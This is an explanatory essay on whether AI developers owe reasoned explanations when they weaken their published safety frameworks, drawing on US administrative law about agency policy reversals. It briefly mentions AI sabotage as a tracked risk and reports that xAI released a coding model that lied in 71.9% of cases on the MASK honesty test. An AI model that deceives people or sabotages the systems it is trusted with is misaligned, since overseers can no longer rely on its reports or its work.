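# What explanation AI developers owe when they change their safety policies

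## AI safety frameworks and the law on agency reversals

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can change it. The best-known frameworks have gone through several versions. New versions often add detail or cover new dangers, but sometimes the developer withdraws a promise, and people who had counted on it want to know why. Government agencies face the same problem when they drop policies that businesses or families had planned around. US courts have spent decades working out what explanation an agency owes the people affected.

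### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI.

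The main frameworks use different terms but have much the same parts: the risks the developer worries about, a threshold for each risk, the safeguards for each threshold, and some rule about who decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers four kinds of danger. Two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and helping well-funded teams develop new ones. The third is sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily and have given access to sensitive assets. The fourth is the automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI, where very fast progress could upset the balance of power between states. Google DeepMind's list partly overlaps with Anthropic's. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs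 and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic's policy does not list as a separate danger.

A threshold is a level of dangerous capability that triggers safeguards named in the framework when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

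Anthropic counts its research-automation threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it is 81-fold (9 × 9). Taking "double" to mean twice the productivity of each researcher would put the threshold in quite a different place. Anthropic reworded this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes that the idea has been hard to define precisely.

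Most safeguards are meant to stop customers from misusing a model or thieves from stealing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the ones it already has. These include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security measures. Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind staff must make a "safety case" before they release a model that has reached a relevant threshold. This is a detailed analysis of how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. For the most advanced research-automation thresholds, the company now asks for the same analysis before the model is used internally on a large scale.

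Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs its safety policy, approve the report and any plans to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems would pose much of the danger anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors.

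Mostly the same people control changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It does not promise to explain the changes, although the changelog includes reasons for most revisions.

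### Why the documents keep changing

Between September 2023 and July 2026 Anthropic issued nine versions:

| Version | Effective date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |

Anthropic published the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy thirteen months after the first. After version 3.0, it published four more versions in nineteen weeks. Google DeepMind has revised its framework more slowly. It published a third version in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026, which added a lower tier of thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

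Developers revise their safety policies partly because they learn. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It disclosed at the same time that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. The longer interval is a weakening, meaning a change that lets a developer do something the old policy forbade or skip something it required. It may also have been sensible, as many weakenings will be. An explanation is useful because without one, an outsider has a hard time telling whether the developer is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

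The effort that protections require also plays a part. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken. He also argued that the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND cannot currently be achieved.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and gave competition as the main reason. The rewrite dropped an implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. The argument is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now use the rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments.

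New law is the other source of pressure. Legislators built on the companies' existing frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic has responded by meeting its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as what Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, called a "voluntary framework". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The two descriptions are compatible, since a commitment can be voluntary, but they suggest different answers to how free the company is to change the policy.

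### How a US agency makes policy

A federal agency is a body that Congress has given a job and the powers to do it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, regulates tobacco products under a 2009 statute that requires it to refuse any new product that is not "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Congress did not spell out what evidence would meet that standard, so the FDA makes policy when it decides what evidence is enough.

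An agency can make policy in several ways. The most formal is rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with the force of law. It can also proceed case by case, granting or refusing individual applications. Finally, it can issue guidance, which tells people how the agency expects to act without binding them the way a rule does.

The FDA used all of these on flavoured e-cigarettes, and the resulting lawsuit reached the Supreme Court. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a note by the law firm Carlton Fields, sets out the history. In 2018 and 2019 the agency assured manufacturers that no particular kind of study was compulsory, and told them that their marketing plans for keeping the products away from young people were "critical". Manufacturers filed more than 6.5 million applications. In August 2021 the agency began refusing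 them in large numbers because they lacked strong enough evidence that flavoured products had benefits over tobacco-flavoured ones. It did not read the marketing plans. That October, after thousands of refusals, it published the final rule on what an application should contain.

### What a court can do about it

A manufacturer in that position can go to court, and the court will apply the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Courts review final decisions, such as a rule or the refusal of a licence, but not drafts or the few matters that a statute leaves wholly to an agency's discretion. A court may overturn a decision because the agency lacked the power to make it, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure. It may also overturn a decision that is, in the Act's words, "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse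 of discretion".

That last ground is the most important here. In practice, arbitrary-and-capricious review tests an agency's explanation. Judges look at the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave. They check that it considered what the statute made relevant, and that its reasons lead from the evidence to the conclusion. They do not ask whether they would have chosen the same policy, so they can uphold one they think foolish. They can also reject one they like if the agency explained it badly. Carlton Fields stresses how narrow the review remains, noting that the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FDA not long after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that stopped courts from giving agencies the last word on what a statute means.

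An agency that loses in court can usually try again, and it may reach the same result with better reasons. The court may set the decision aside, which normally restores whatever was in force before, or send it back to the agency to reconsider, and it often does both. Some courts send a decision back but leave it in force while the agency reconsiders.

The classic example is a pair of Supreme Court decisions, both called *Chenery*. In 1943 the Court rejected an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the precedents the commission had cited did not support it. The commission reconsidered the matter, reached the same result on grounds drawn from its own experience, and won in 1947. Its lawyers could not have saved the first order by offering those grounds in court, because judges do not accept reasons first given after the agency has made its decision.

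Courts make some allowance for errors that did not affect the outcome. In the e-cigarette case, the FDA did not contest the lower court's finding that it had arbitrarily changed its position on marketing plans. It argued that the error was harmless because it had already rejected plans indistinguishable from this manufacturer's. The Supreme Court thought the lower court had been too quick to require a new decision even where one would be pointless, but it did not accept the FDA's version of the test either, and left the lower court to decide the question.

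A lawsuit over a reversal can end with the agency keeping the same policy and explaining it at greater length. Even then, the suit gives people time to adjust while the agency redoes its work. The rule also has an effect before anyone sues, because officials who know that a court will hold them to the reasons they give at the time have cause to check that they have reasons when they decide.

### Four questions about a change

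When an agency departs from its own earlier policy, courts apply the change-in-position doctrine, which can be divided into four questions. Did the agency change its policy? Did it acknowledge the change, or act as though the new policy had always been in place? Are its reasons for the change good ones, in light of the evidence? Did it weigh serious reliance interests, meaning what people stood to lose because they had acted on the expectation that the old policy would continue? In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court described two steps, asking first whether the agency changed course and then whether it gave a satisfactory reason, and it treated awareness of the change and attention to reliance as conditions on the agency's freedom to change. Using four questions makes it easier to see which part of an explanation is missing. An agency that meets these requirements may reverse itself,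 and the doctrine doesn't prevent it from doing so again a few years later.

The law on agency reversals does not apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Administrative Procedure Act defines an agency as an authority of the United States government, and a company does not become one by publishing a document that reads like a regulation. California now requires a published justification for some changes to a safety framework, but no user, employee or rival can ask a judge to set aside a new version under the Administrative Procedure Act because the reasons were thin. It is not obvious that they should be able to. An agency holds public power and must pursue goals set by statute, while a developer wrote its own promises and could have made none. Such a company may owe only a plain admission that it has changed course, or it may owe some or all of the duties that bind an agency.

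## Why a private AI company might owe an explanation

The Administrative Procedure Act gives nobody a claim on an AI developer, so an argument that developers owe explanations has to start somewhere else. One version starts with what the companies do and what they have told people:

1. A developer's decisions expose people to serious risks that they did not agree to.
2. The developer published commitments about those risks and invited others to trust them.
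3. Having to give reasons improves decisions and lets others hold the decider to account.
4. The cost of giving reasons is acceptable.
5. So a developer that weakens a commitment owes a reasoned explanation.

The argument depends on both the risk and the promise. If risk alone created the duty, a developer would have to explain every dangerous decision, even one that didn't change a policy. The duty would cover any public pledge if a promise were enough on its own, and few people would think a pledge about office recycling worth the effort of explaining.

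### Power without public office

Much of the evidence of risk comes from developers' own safety frameworks, which they wrote because they expect to build models that could help people make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Customers accept terms of service before they use a model, but an engineered virus could also infect people who have never used a chatbot or agreed to any terms.

It is harder to say how much risk a policy change adds. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its implied promise to pause. But they add that the rewrite did not lower any of the company's existing protections, and they had never thought a pause was likely. The change adds even less risk if rivals would release similar models regardless. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to estimate the added risk unless the developer tells them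 why it made the change and what it expects to happen as a result.

A more basic objection is that companies, unlike government agencies, have no duty to explain themselves. An agency must give reasons because Congress delegated public power to it. Carmakers and chemical plants also endanger strangers, and the law deals with them through safety rules and claims for damages. Few people expect a carmaker to publish its reasons whenever it revises an internal crash test.

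Whether this objection succeeds depends on why agencies owe reasons. In *Reasoned Administration*, Mashaw (2007) compared American and European law and found that courts nearly always gave practical answers to this question. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare benefits, the Supreme Court wanted officials to state their reasons, to show that they had based their decisions on the law and the evidence from the hearing. A year later, in a case about the route of a highway, it wanted reasons because judges cannot review a decision without knowing its basis. On this account, the right to reasons is what Mashaw calls "parasitic" on a right to a hearing or to review by a court. People harmed by an AI developer's change of policy have neither right, so the developer would not owe them an explanation.

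Mashaw thinks the practical account leaves out what matters most. He borrows the philosopher John Gardner's idea that people make sense of their lives by having reasons for what they do. An authority that acts on people without giving reasons treats them as objects, though they can judge reasons for themselves. Mashaw also points out that in a democracy, voters do not choose the officials who write most rules, and those officials have only a weak link to elected politicians. Their power is acceptable largely because they claim expert knowledge, and their explanations are the only evidence that they have used it.

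The point about expertise applies fairly well to AI developers. Nobody outside Anthropic chose its Responsible Scaling Officer, and the case for letting the company judge its own models rests on its staff knowing more about them than anyone else. The point about authority applies less well, because Mashaw has in mind people who can command and punish, and Anthropic cannot order the public to do anything. Staszewski's *Reason-Giving and Accountability* also concerns public officials, and argues that they should give explanations which free and equal citizens with competing views could accept. But a bystander, like a citizen, cannot easily leave. A customer who dislikes a developer's new policy can cancel a subscription, but would still be exposed to a pandemic that the developer's model helped cause.

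The signers of the Declaration of Independence also gave reasons to an audience that had lent them no power. They wrote that respect for the opinions of mankind required them to declare why they were separating from Britain. Kochan (2026) argues that they saw this as a moral duty to fulfil before they acted, and not simply as a way to win support.

Mashaw points out that under US law, the firms an agency regulates can most easily get reasons for its decisions. When an agency declines to act against a violator, the people its rules protect usually cannot get a hearing or a court's review, so they cannot demand reasons either. Bystanders to AI development are in much the same position, and a duty to give them reasons would in this respect go further than the law on agencies does. Mashaw regards the gap as a defect in that law, which is a reason not to copy it in a duty for AI developers.

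So the objection from public power is partly right. It refutes the idea that a developer owes everything an agency owes, enforced in the same way, but a developer may still owe reasons to the people it puts at risk.

### A promise with an escape clause

Developers can also say that they made their promises voluntarily and warned that they might revise them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic went much further and said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, the company would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that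 all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

An escape clause allows a developer to change course, but not necessarily without explanation. Someone who offers a friend a lift to the airport "unless something comes up" is free to cancel, but the friend can fairly expect a call explaining what came up. Reasons matter more when the clause has conditions, because outsiders often cannot tell whether those conditions have been met. If Anthropic had relied on its footnote, people would have wanted to know which rival it meant and which protections that rival lacked.

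The impression a developer gives of its promise matters, as well as the exact wording. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct people who read it that way. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky describes the promise as an implied commitment, while some critics think it was firmer than the company now suggests. But a company that benefits when people read its promise generously is in a weak position to insist on a strict reading when it wants to withdraw.

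If a developer announces that it has withdrawn a promise, people can adjust to the change, but they need to know the reasons to decide how far to trust the promises that remain. If the developer drops a test because it turned out to measure the wrong thing, its other commitments are probably as reliable as before. But if it drops the test because rivals are catching up, all its other expensive commitments are in some doubt.

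Because the promises are voluntary, they create only a limited duty to explain. If a developer had said prominently, from the start, that it might abandon any part of its policy for commercial reasons, it would owe very little when it did so, because few people would have placed much weight on the policy. A developer that never published a framework still imposes risks and may owe some account of them, but it has no duty to explain a change because it has no commitment to weaken. It is uncomfortable that companies that made promises owe more than those that made none. But ordinary promises work the same way, and the better remedy is to press the silent companies to say what they will do.

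Williams and Freund describe three choices that Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and stop when its protections fell short. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain itself openly and put other measures in place. They prefer the third choice because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not follow. That seems right, but it makes the explanation important, because without one the company would simply be breaking its promise.

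### What giving reasons does

Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* brings together many of legal scholars' theories about how giving reasons improves decisions. The political scientist Martin Shapiro thought that people who must give reasons weigh the pros and cons more carefully and are less prone to self-interested or arbitrary choices. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, observed that writing reasons down takes time, which makes decisions less hasty. He also thought the requirement would prevent some decisions altogether, since an official whose only plausible reason is shameful cannot publish it. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that reasons that seemed adequate in private prove inadequate when written down.

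The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose a team wants to drop a test because the next model is about to fail it. If the company must publish a reason, someone has to look for a better one and may find that none exists.

Schauer also saw that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives a reason takes on a mild commitment about future cases. Anthropic, for example, said it moved to six-monthly assessments because its teams needed time to test well. If it later wanted to extend the interval to a year, people could ask whether six months still left too little time to test well. They could not have asked that if the company had changed the interval without giving a reason.

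Williams and Freund used Anthropic's published reasons for its February 2026 rewrite in much this way, which let them both agree with the company and criticise it more precisely. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after working through the company's case, and came to agree that no developer can solve the problem of competition alone. If only strong regulation can solve it, they wrote, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

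Some reasons are unsafe to publish, since a full account of why a safeguard was too weak might tell thieves how to beat it. Deeks studied a similar problem in US national security, where officials often write reasons that only other officials will read. She argues that secret reasons still improve decisions and constrain the people who make them, though less strongly than public ones, and that governments should give public reasons whenever they can. AI companies could also give reasons internally. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic shares unredacted versions of its risk reports with staff who hold its regular clearance. It could give the same staff its full reasons for a policy change and publish as much as is safe.

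### The boilerplate problem

Sceptics doubt that any of this happens in practice. The legal realists, who were influential in American law about a century ago, held that judges usually decide first and find reasons afterwards. A large company can hire people who are skilled at justifying decisions it has already made. A sentence about learning from experience in a fast-moving field would fit almost any change to a safety framework, so it wouldn't help readers understand why a particular change was made.

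Corporate governance codes have long imposed a similar duty. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code of good practice, on matters such as how many directors should be independent, or explain any departures from it. Other European countries adopted the same approach, known as "comply or explain". Many of the explanations have been thin. Some companies used stock phrases, or wrote that an arrangement suited their circumstances without describing them. The system mostly leaves shareholders to decide whether a reason is good enough.

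Such a system would be even easier for AI developers to satisfy than for listed companies. Listed companies explain departures from a code that someone else wrote, while an AI developer writes its own policy. Shareholders can also vote against directors who give inadequate explanations, but most people exposed to the risks of AI have no vote at any developer.

Stiglitz's laboratory experiments in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* suggest that people abuse a position of trust less often when they must give reasons. The effect was powerful, but mainly when someone else reviewed whether the reasons were reasonable.

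Evidence from real officials is scarce because courts and agencies explain nearly every important decision, leaving researchers few unexplained ones for comparison. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, found an exception in federal contracting. One programme steers contracts to small businesses whose owners are socially or economically disadvantaged. Before March 2011, officials could award these contracts without competitive bidding or explanation. After that, they had to publish a justification, approved by an official, for any such contract worth more than $20 million. The rules on when to seek competing bids stayed the same, as did the treatment of smaller contracts.

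Stiglitz studied about 2,500 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. He measured how much more often officials sought competing bids for large contracts after the reform, then subtracted the change for small contracts, which the new requirement did not cover. The difference was 31 to 35 percentage points once he controlled for year and agency. It barely changed when he excluded contracts within $1 million of the threshold, where officials might have lowered the price to avoid the requirement. He also found little sign that the bidding rates for large and small contracts had already begun to diverge in the year before the reform.

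This is good evidence that a duty to explain can change what people do. Boilerplate could not undermine most of the change, because officials often avoided the choice they would have had to explain. If a similar duty works on AI developers, much of its effect may be to deter them from weakening their safety policies, and the explanations they do publish could be quite dull.

The comparison is limited, however, because officials needed approval as well as a published justification, and the study cannot separate their effects. Together with the laboratory results, the study suggests that a developer which writes, approves and publishes its own explanation will feel less pressure than a contracting officer did. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, so it could send back a poor explanation. Outside readers can criticise an explanation but cannot stop the change. Giving reasons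 probably improves decisions and helps people hold the decider to account, but how much depends heavily on who reads the reasons and what those readers can do.

### Slower changes and vaguer promises

The contracting study also found drawbacks to the reform. The number of large contracts fell by roughly half relative to the number of small ones. Firms with addresses in or near Washington won more of the large contracts and firms owned by Native American tribes won fewer, possibly because Washington firms had easier access to lawyers who knew how to write a justification. Stiglitz could not tell whether the missing contracts were favours officials were embarrassed to defend or good projects they gave up on.

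Administrative lawyers have argued about this kind of problem for decades under the name "ossification". In 1992, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that since the mid-1970s, courts, Congress and the White House had placed so many demands on agencies that they could no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time. According to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*, he also claimed that agencies had begun to set policy by other means to avoid the trouble of making rules. Even Mashaw, who wants officials to give reasons more widely, accepts that courts' demands may seriously impede regulation.

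Researchers who looked for ossification in the data have mostly found little. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined every rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued through public notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. It compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed, and found the evidence for a serious or widespread problem mixed and relatively weak. The department was still issuing historically large numbers of rules in the later period, and doing so fairly quickly. An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although the benefit seemed to fade or reverse for proposals that had been waiting a long time.

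A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors write about recent scholarship, describes two smaller studies with similar findings. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and found almost no connection between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back and concluded that the courts had not significantly impeded the agencies' goals.

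Richard Pierce, another administrative lawyer, was not persuaded. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argues that the problem is serious by any plausible standard, and that many people with expert knowledge of particular agencies say so. He has a point about the choice of standard, since an agency can issue more rules than it did in 1960 and still issue far fewer than its job requires. Counts of published rules also leave out those that officials never tried to write. But expert opinion is imperfect evidence too, because people who work on regulation notice the rules that got stuck. The studies do make it hard to believe that having to give reasons brings policymaking to a halt.

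Explaining a decision is also more work for an agency, which must answer important public comments and build a record that can survive a lawsuit. A developer would only have to write down why it made its decision. As Mashaw recounts, Justice Thurgood Marshall answered a similar complaint in 1972 by writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". That understates the difficulty a little, because several executives may support a change for different reasons, and their lawyers will worry about how each sentence might look in court. But the task is manageable. Stiglitz reproduces part of a justification, about five pages long, that federal officials published for extending an office lease at Kennedy Airport by three years without competing bids. An AI company could probably write as much when it relaxes its protection against biological weapons.

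Requiring an explanation should not cause much delay either, as long as nobody outside the company has to approve it before the change takes effect. Having to write a few pages of reasons for each new version would hardly have stopped Anthropic from revising its policy frequently in 2026. Williams and Freund expect safety frameworks to need continual revision as models improve. A requirement demanding enough to discourage those revisions would do harm, because it would make bad commitments harder to change as well as good ones.

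The risk that developers will promise less is more serious. People avoid triggering burdensome requirements when they can. The published version of *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025) reports that sophisticated parties sorted themselves around the $20 million line. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning part of its old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. A developer that expects trouble whenever it weakens a firm promise could write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

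Replacing a firm promise with a vague one weakens it, so a developer that did this would have to explain the change. That doesn't address a developer whose first framework is vague. Vague promises are worth less to customers, regulators and prospective staff who want to know what a company will do, but nobody has measured whether this is enough to keep developers specific. The sensible response is to keep the duty light, because a developer has much less reason to avoid firm promises if it has to publish an honest account of a few pages than if it has to prove its case to a hostile panel.

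### What kind of duty is left

These objections leave a duty that is mainly moral. A developer that weakens a commitment should explain what it changed and why to the people it puts at risk and the people whose trust it asked for. It should support its reasons with evidence where it can, and consider those who made plans around the old policy. This duty covers most of what courts look for when an agency reverses a policy, but it doesn't give courts the power to cancel the change.

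The duty is also political, because developers are making decisions about public safety that people would normally expect a government to make, or at least to supervise. Legislators, journalists and the companies' own staff can reasonably demand an explanation, and can think worse of a company that refuses. Mashaw distinguishes "hard law", which courts enforce, from "soft law", which works through codes of conduct, auditors and ombudsmen. He thinks officials have a general duty to give reasons but that courts should enforce only part of it. When he wrote, the EU's founding treaty required its institutions to state reasons for general measures, though people had no general right to challenge those measures in court.

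The moral argument does not by itself create a legal duty or give anyone a right to sue. A legal duty needs something more, such as a statute like California's, and there are good reasons not to invent a right to sue. If a judge restored an old safety framework because the company had explained the new one badly, the judge would be holding the company to a promise it never had to make, and other companies might then avoid making such promises.

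The duty is much weaker when a developer tightens its policy. Adding a safeguard does not expose anyone to a new risk from the developer, and people who trusted the old promise still have what they were promised. Comply-or-explain rules similarly require an explanation only for departing from the standard, so a contracting officer who seeks competing bids does not have to justify the decision. Agencies must explain a stricter rule as carefully as a looser one because regulated firms will have to pay for it, but an AI developer that tightens its own policy bears most of the cost itself.

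When a private AI company changes its safety policies, it can also burden people outside the company. A stricter filter on biology questions might shut out vaccine researchers who had built their work around a model, and they could fairly ask for a reason. In most cases, a sentence or two in a changelog would be enough.

Many revisions tighten some commitments and weaken others, and the developer will naturally prefer to talk about the ones it tightened. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added regular risk reports and removed the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund think the reports partly make up for the lost promise. Even if they made up for it entirely, Anthropic would owe a separate explanation for dropping the promise, because the reports do not provide a pause to anyone who had counted on one.

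## What counts as a change, and admitting it

A developer that owes an explanation for weakening its policy can avoid giving one by denying that anything has changed. It can call new wording a clarification, or keep the old wording and interpret it differently. It can also just stop doing what it promised. Agencies do these things too, so a court decides whether an agency changed its position before it reviews the agency's reasons.

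### Changes and things that resemble them

A developer changes its position when it gives a different answer to a question it had already answered. Readers can check by comparing what the old and new policies require of the company in one concrete situation. If the requirements differ, the company has changed its policy, whatever it calls the revision.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every major new model for help with biological weapons before release. Only the first event below is a change in that promise:

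| Event | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Replaces one answer with another | It now promises the test within thirty days after release |
| Clarification | Picks one of two readings that the old words could fairly bear | It explains that "release" includes early access for paying customers |
| Filling a gap | Answers a question that the old policy left open | It adds a rule for models that only its own staff use |
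| Applying a vague rule | Uses judgement that the old policy left to it | It decides that a small update is not a "major" model |
| Failure to comply | Breaks a rule that is still in force | It releases a major model without the test |
| Lapse | Stops keeping a promise without ever withdrawing it | It disbands the testing team and nobody runs the test again |

A company that has changed a rule can defend the new one, but if it has broken a rule, it should admit the breach and put it right. Arguing that a different rule would have been wiser does not excuse the breach.

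Real cases are harder to classify. Gallagher describes one in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Unless the rule already had an exception for coding models, xAI either broke it or changed it without saying so.

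Google's framework has a vaguer rule, which calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the ones for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that Google had run others. The extra thinking time probably explains part of the gap between the scores. Still, if Google had relied on the old evaluations alone, it would have needed a very strained reading of "material".

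Anthropic has published an unusually frank list of its own failures to comply. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the old policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in the model. Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it revised the policy accordingly. It disclosed both that it had fallen short of the old rule and that it had written a new one. If it had announced only the new rule, the announcement would have hidden the breach.

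### The "surprise switcheroo"

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a change. Two companies had asked the FDA for permission to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, and the agency refused. They argued that it had told applicants one thing and then judged them by another. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Its majority accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo", according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

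Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, sets out the four changes that the companies alleged:

- **Studies.** The FDA had indicated that applicants did not need long, expensive research such as randomised trials, then refused them for not having done any.
- **Comparisons.** It had let applicants choose which products to compare theirs with, then faulted them for leaving out tobacco-flavoured ones.
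- **Devices.** Its guidance had treated some types of device as more urgent than others, but it refused fruit, sweet and dessert flavours in all of them.
- **Marketing plans.** It had asked for plans to keep the products away from young people, then ignored them.

The Supreme Court found no change on the first three points. The companies could quote passages that seemed to favour one kind of study or another, but these had so many caveats that none amounted to a "hard-and-fast commitment", in the Court's words. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) also quotes the Court's description of the FDA's earlier positions as "largely noncommittal". It was enough that the refusals were reasonably consistent with the guidance and did not directly contradict it, even if they did not match it perfectly.

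The marketing plans were different because the FDA had plainly indicated that it would consider them, and the agency conceded that it had changed its position.

Justice Alito, who wrote the opinion, described the FDA as "feeling its way towards a final stance". Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the FDA had instead deliberately given manufacturers flexibility to decide what evidence to offer. Both descriptions fit parts of AI safety frameworks, where some wording is loose because the developer is undecided and some because it wants room for judgement. In either case, the developer does not change its position merely by settling the question later.

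The opinion gives clear examples of change, such as an agency rescinding a regulation or disavowing its earlier actions, but it leaves much unsettled. An agency can also change its position by expanding or abandoning enforcement, and Hall points out that the amount of enforcement always fluctuates, so it is hard to know how large a shift has to be. He thinks everyone in the case assumed that only a material change would count. He also notes that the Court barely distinguished between binding regulations and guidance, even though every modern FDA guidance document begins with a notice that it isn't binding.

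### Why vague promises are easier to leave

In this ruling, the FDA got into trouble over the one subject on which it had been clear, while its hedging protected it on the other three. AI developers could learn from this that vague commitments are safer to make. If one company writes "we will stop training" and another writes "we will take appropriate measures", and both keep training, only the first has to announce a change. Someone who counted announced weakenings would conclude that the second company was more reliable.

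The Court had good reasons to be lenient with the FDA. Agencies need to share tentative views while they work out a new system, and applicants benefit from hearing them. If judges treated every hint as a commitment, officials would publish fewer of them. The real standard also always came from the statute, not the FDA's guidance.

These reasons are weaker for an AI developer. A board-approved safety framework is a finished policy, and usually no underlying statute sets the actual level of protection. A better model is the rule in contract law that courts may read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The developer could have chosen clearer words, and may have gained customers or staff from a generous reading.

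Whether a company has changed its policy should be judged against what a careful outsider would have expected at the time, given the whole document and how the company described it. By this standard, a company that wrote "we hope to" has not promised anything, but one that presented a sentence as a firm commitment cannot later fall back on the loosest reading of it.

No rule about changes can apply to a developer that was vague from the start and never claimed otherwise, because such a developer has no definite position to depart from. Critics have to object to the vagueness itself, preferably when the company first publishes the policy.

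### Swearing on television

The duty to admit a change comes from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can punish broadcasters for indecency, including by taking away their licences. According to Quimbee's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, a summary for law students, the FCC's original policy distinguished repeated, literal use of an offensive word from spontaneous, non-literal use. Before 2004, the FCC did not act against "isolated or fleeting" expletives.

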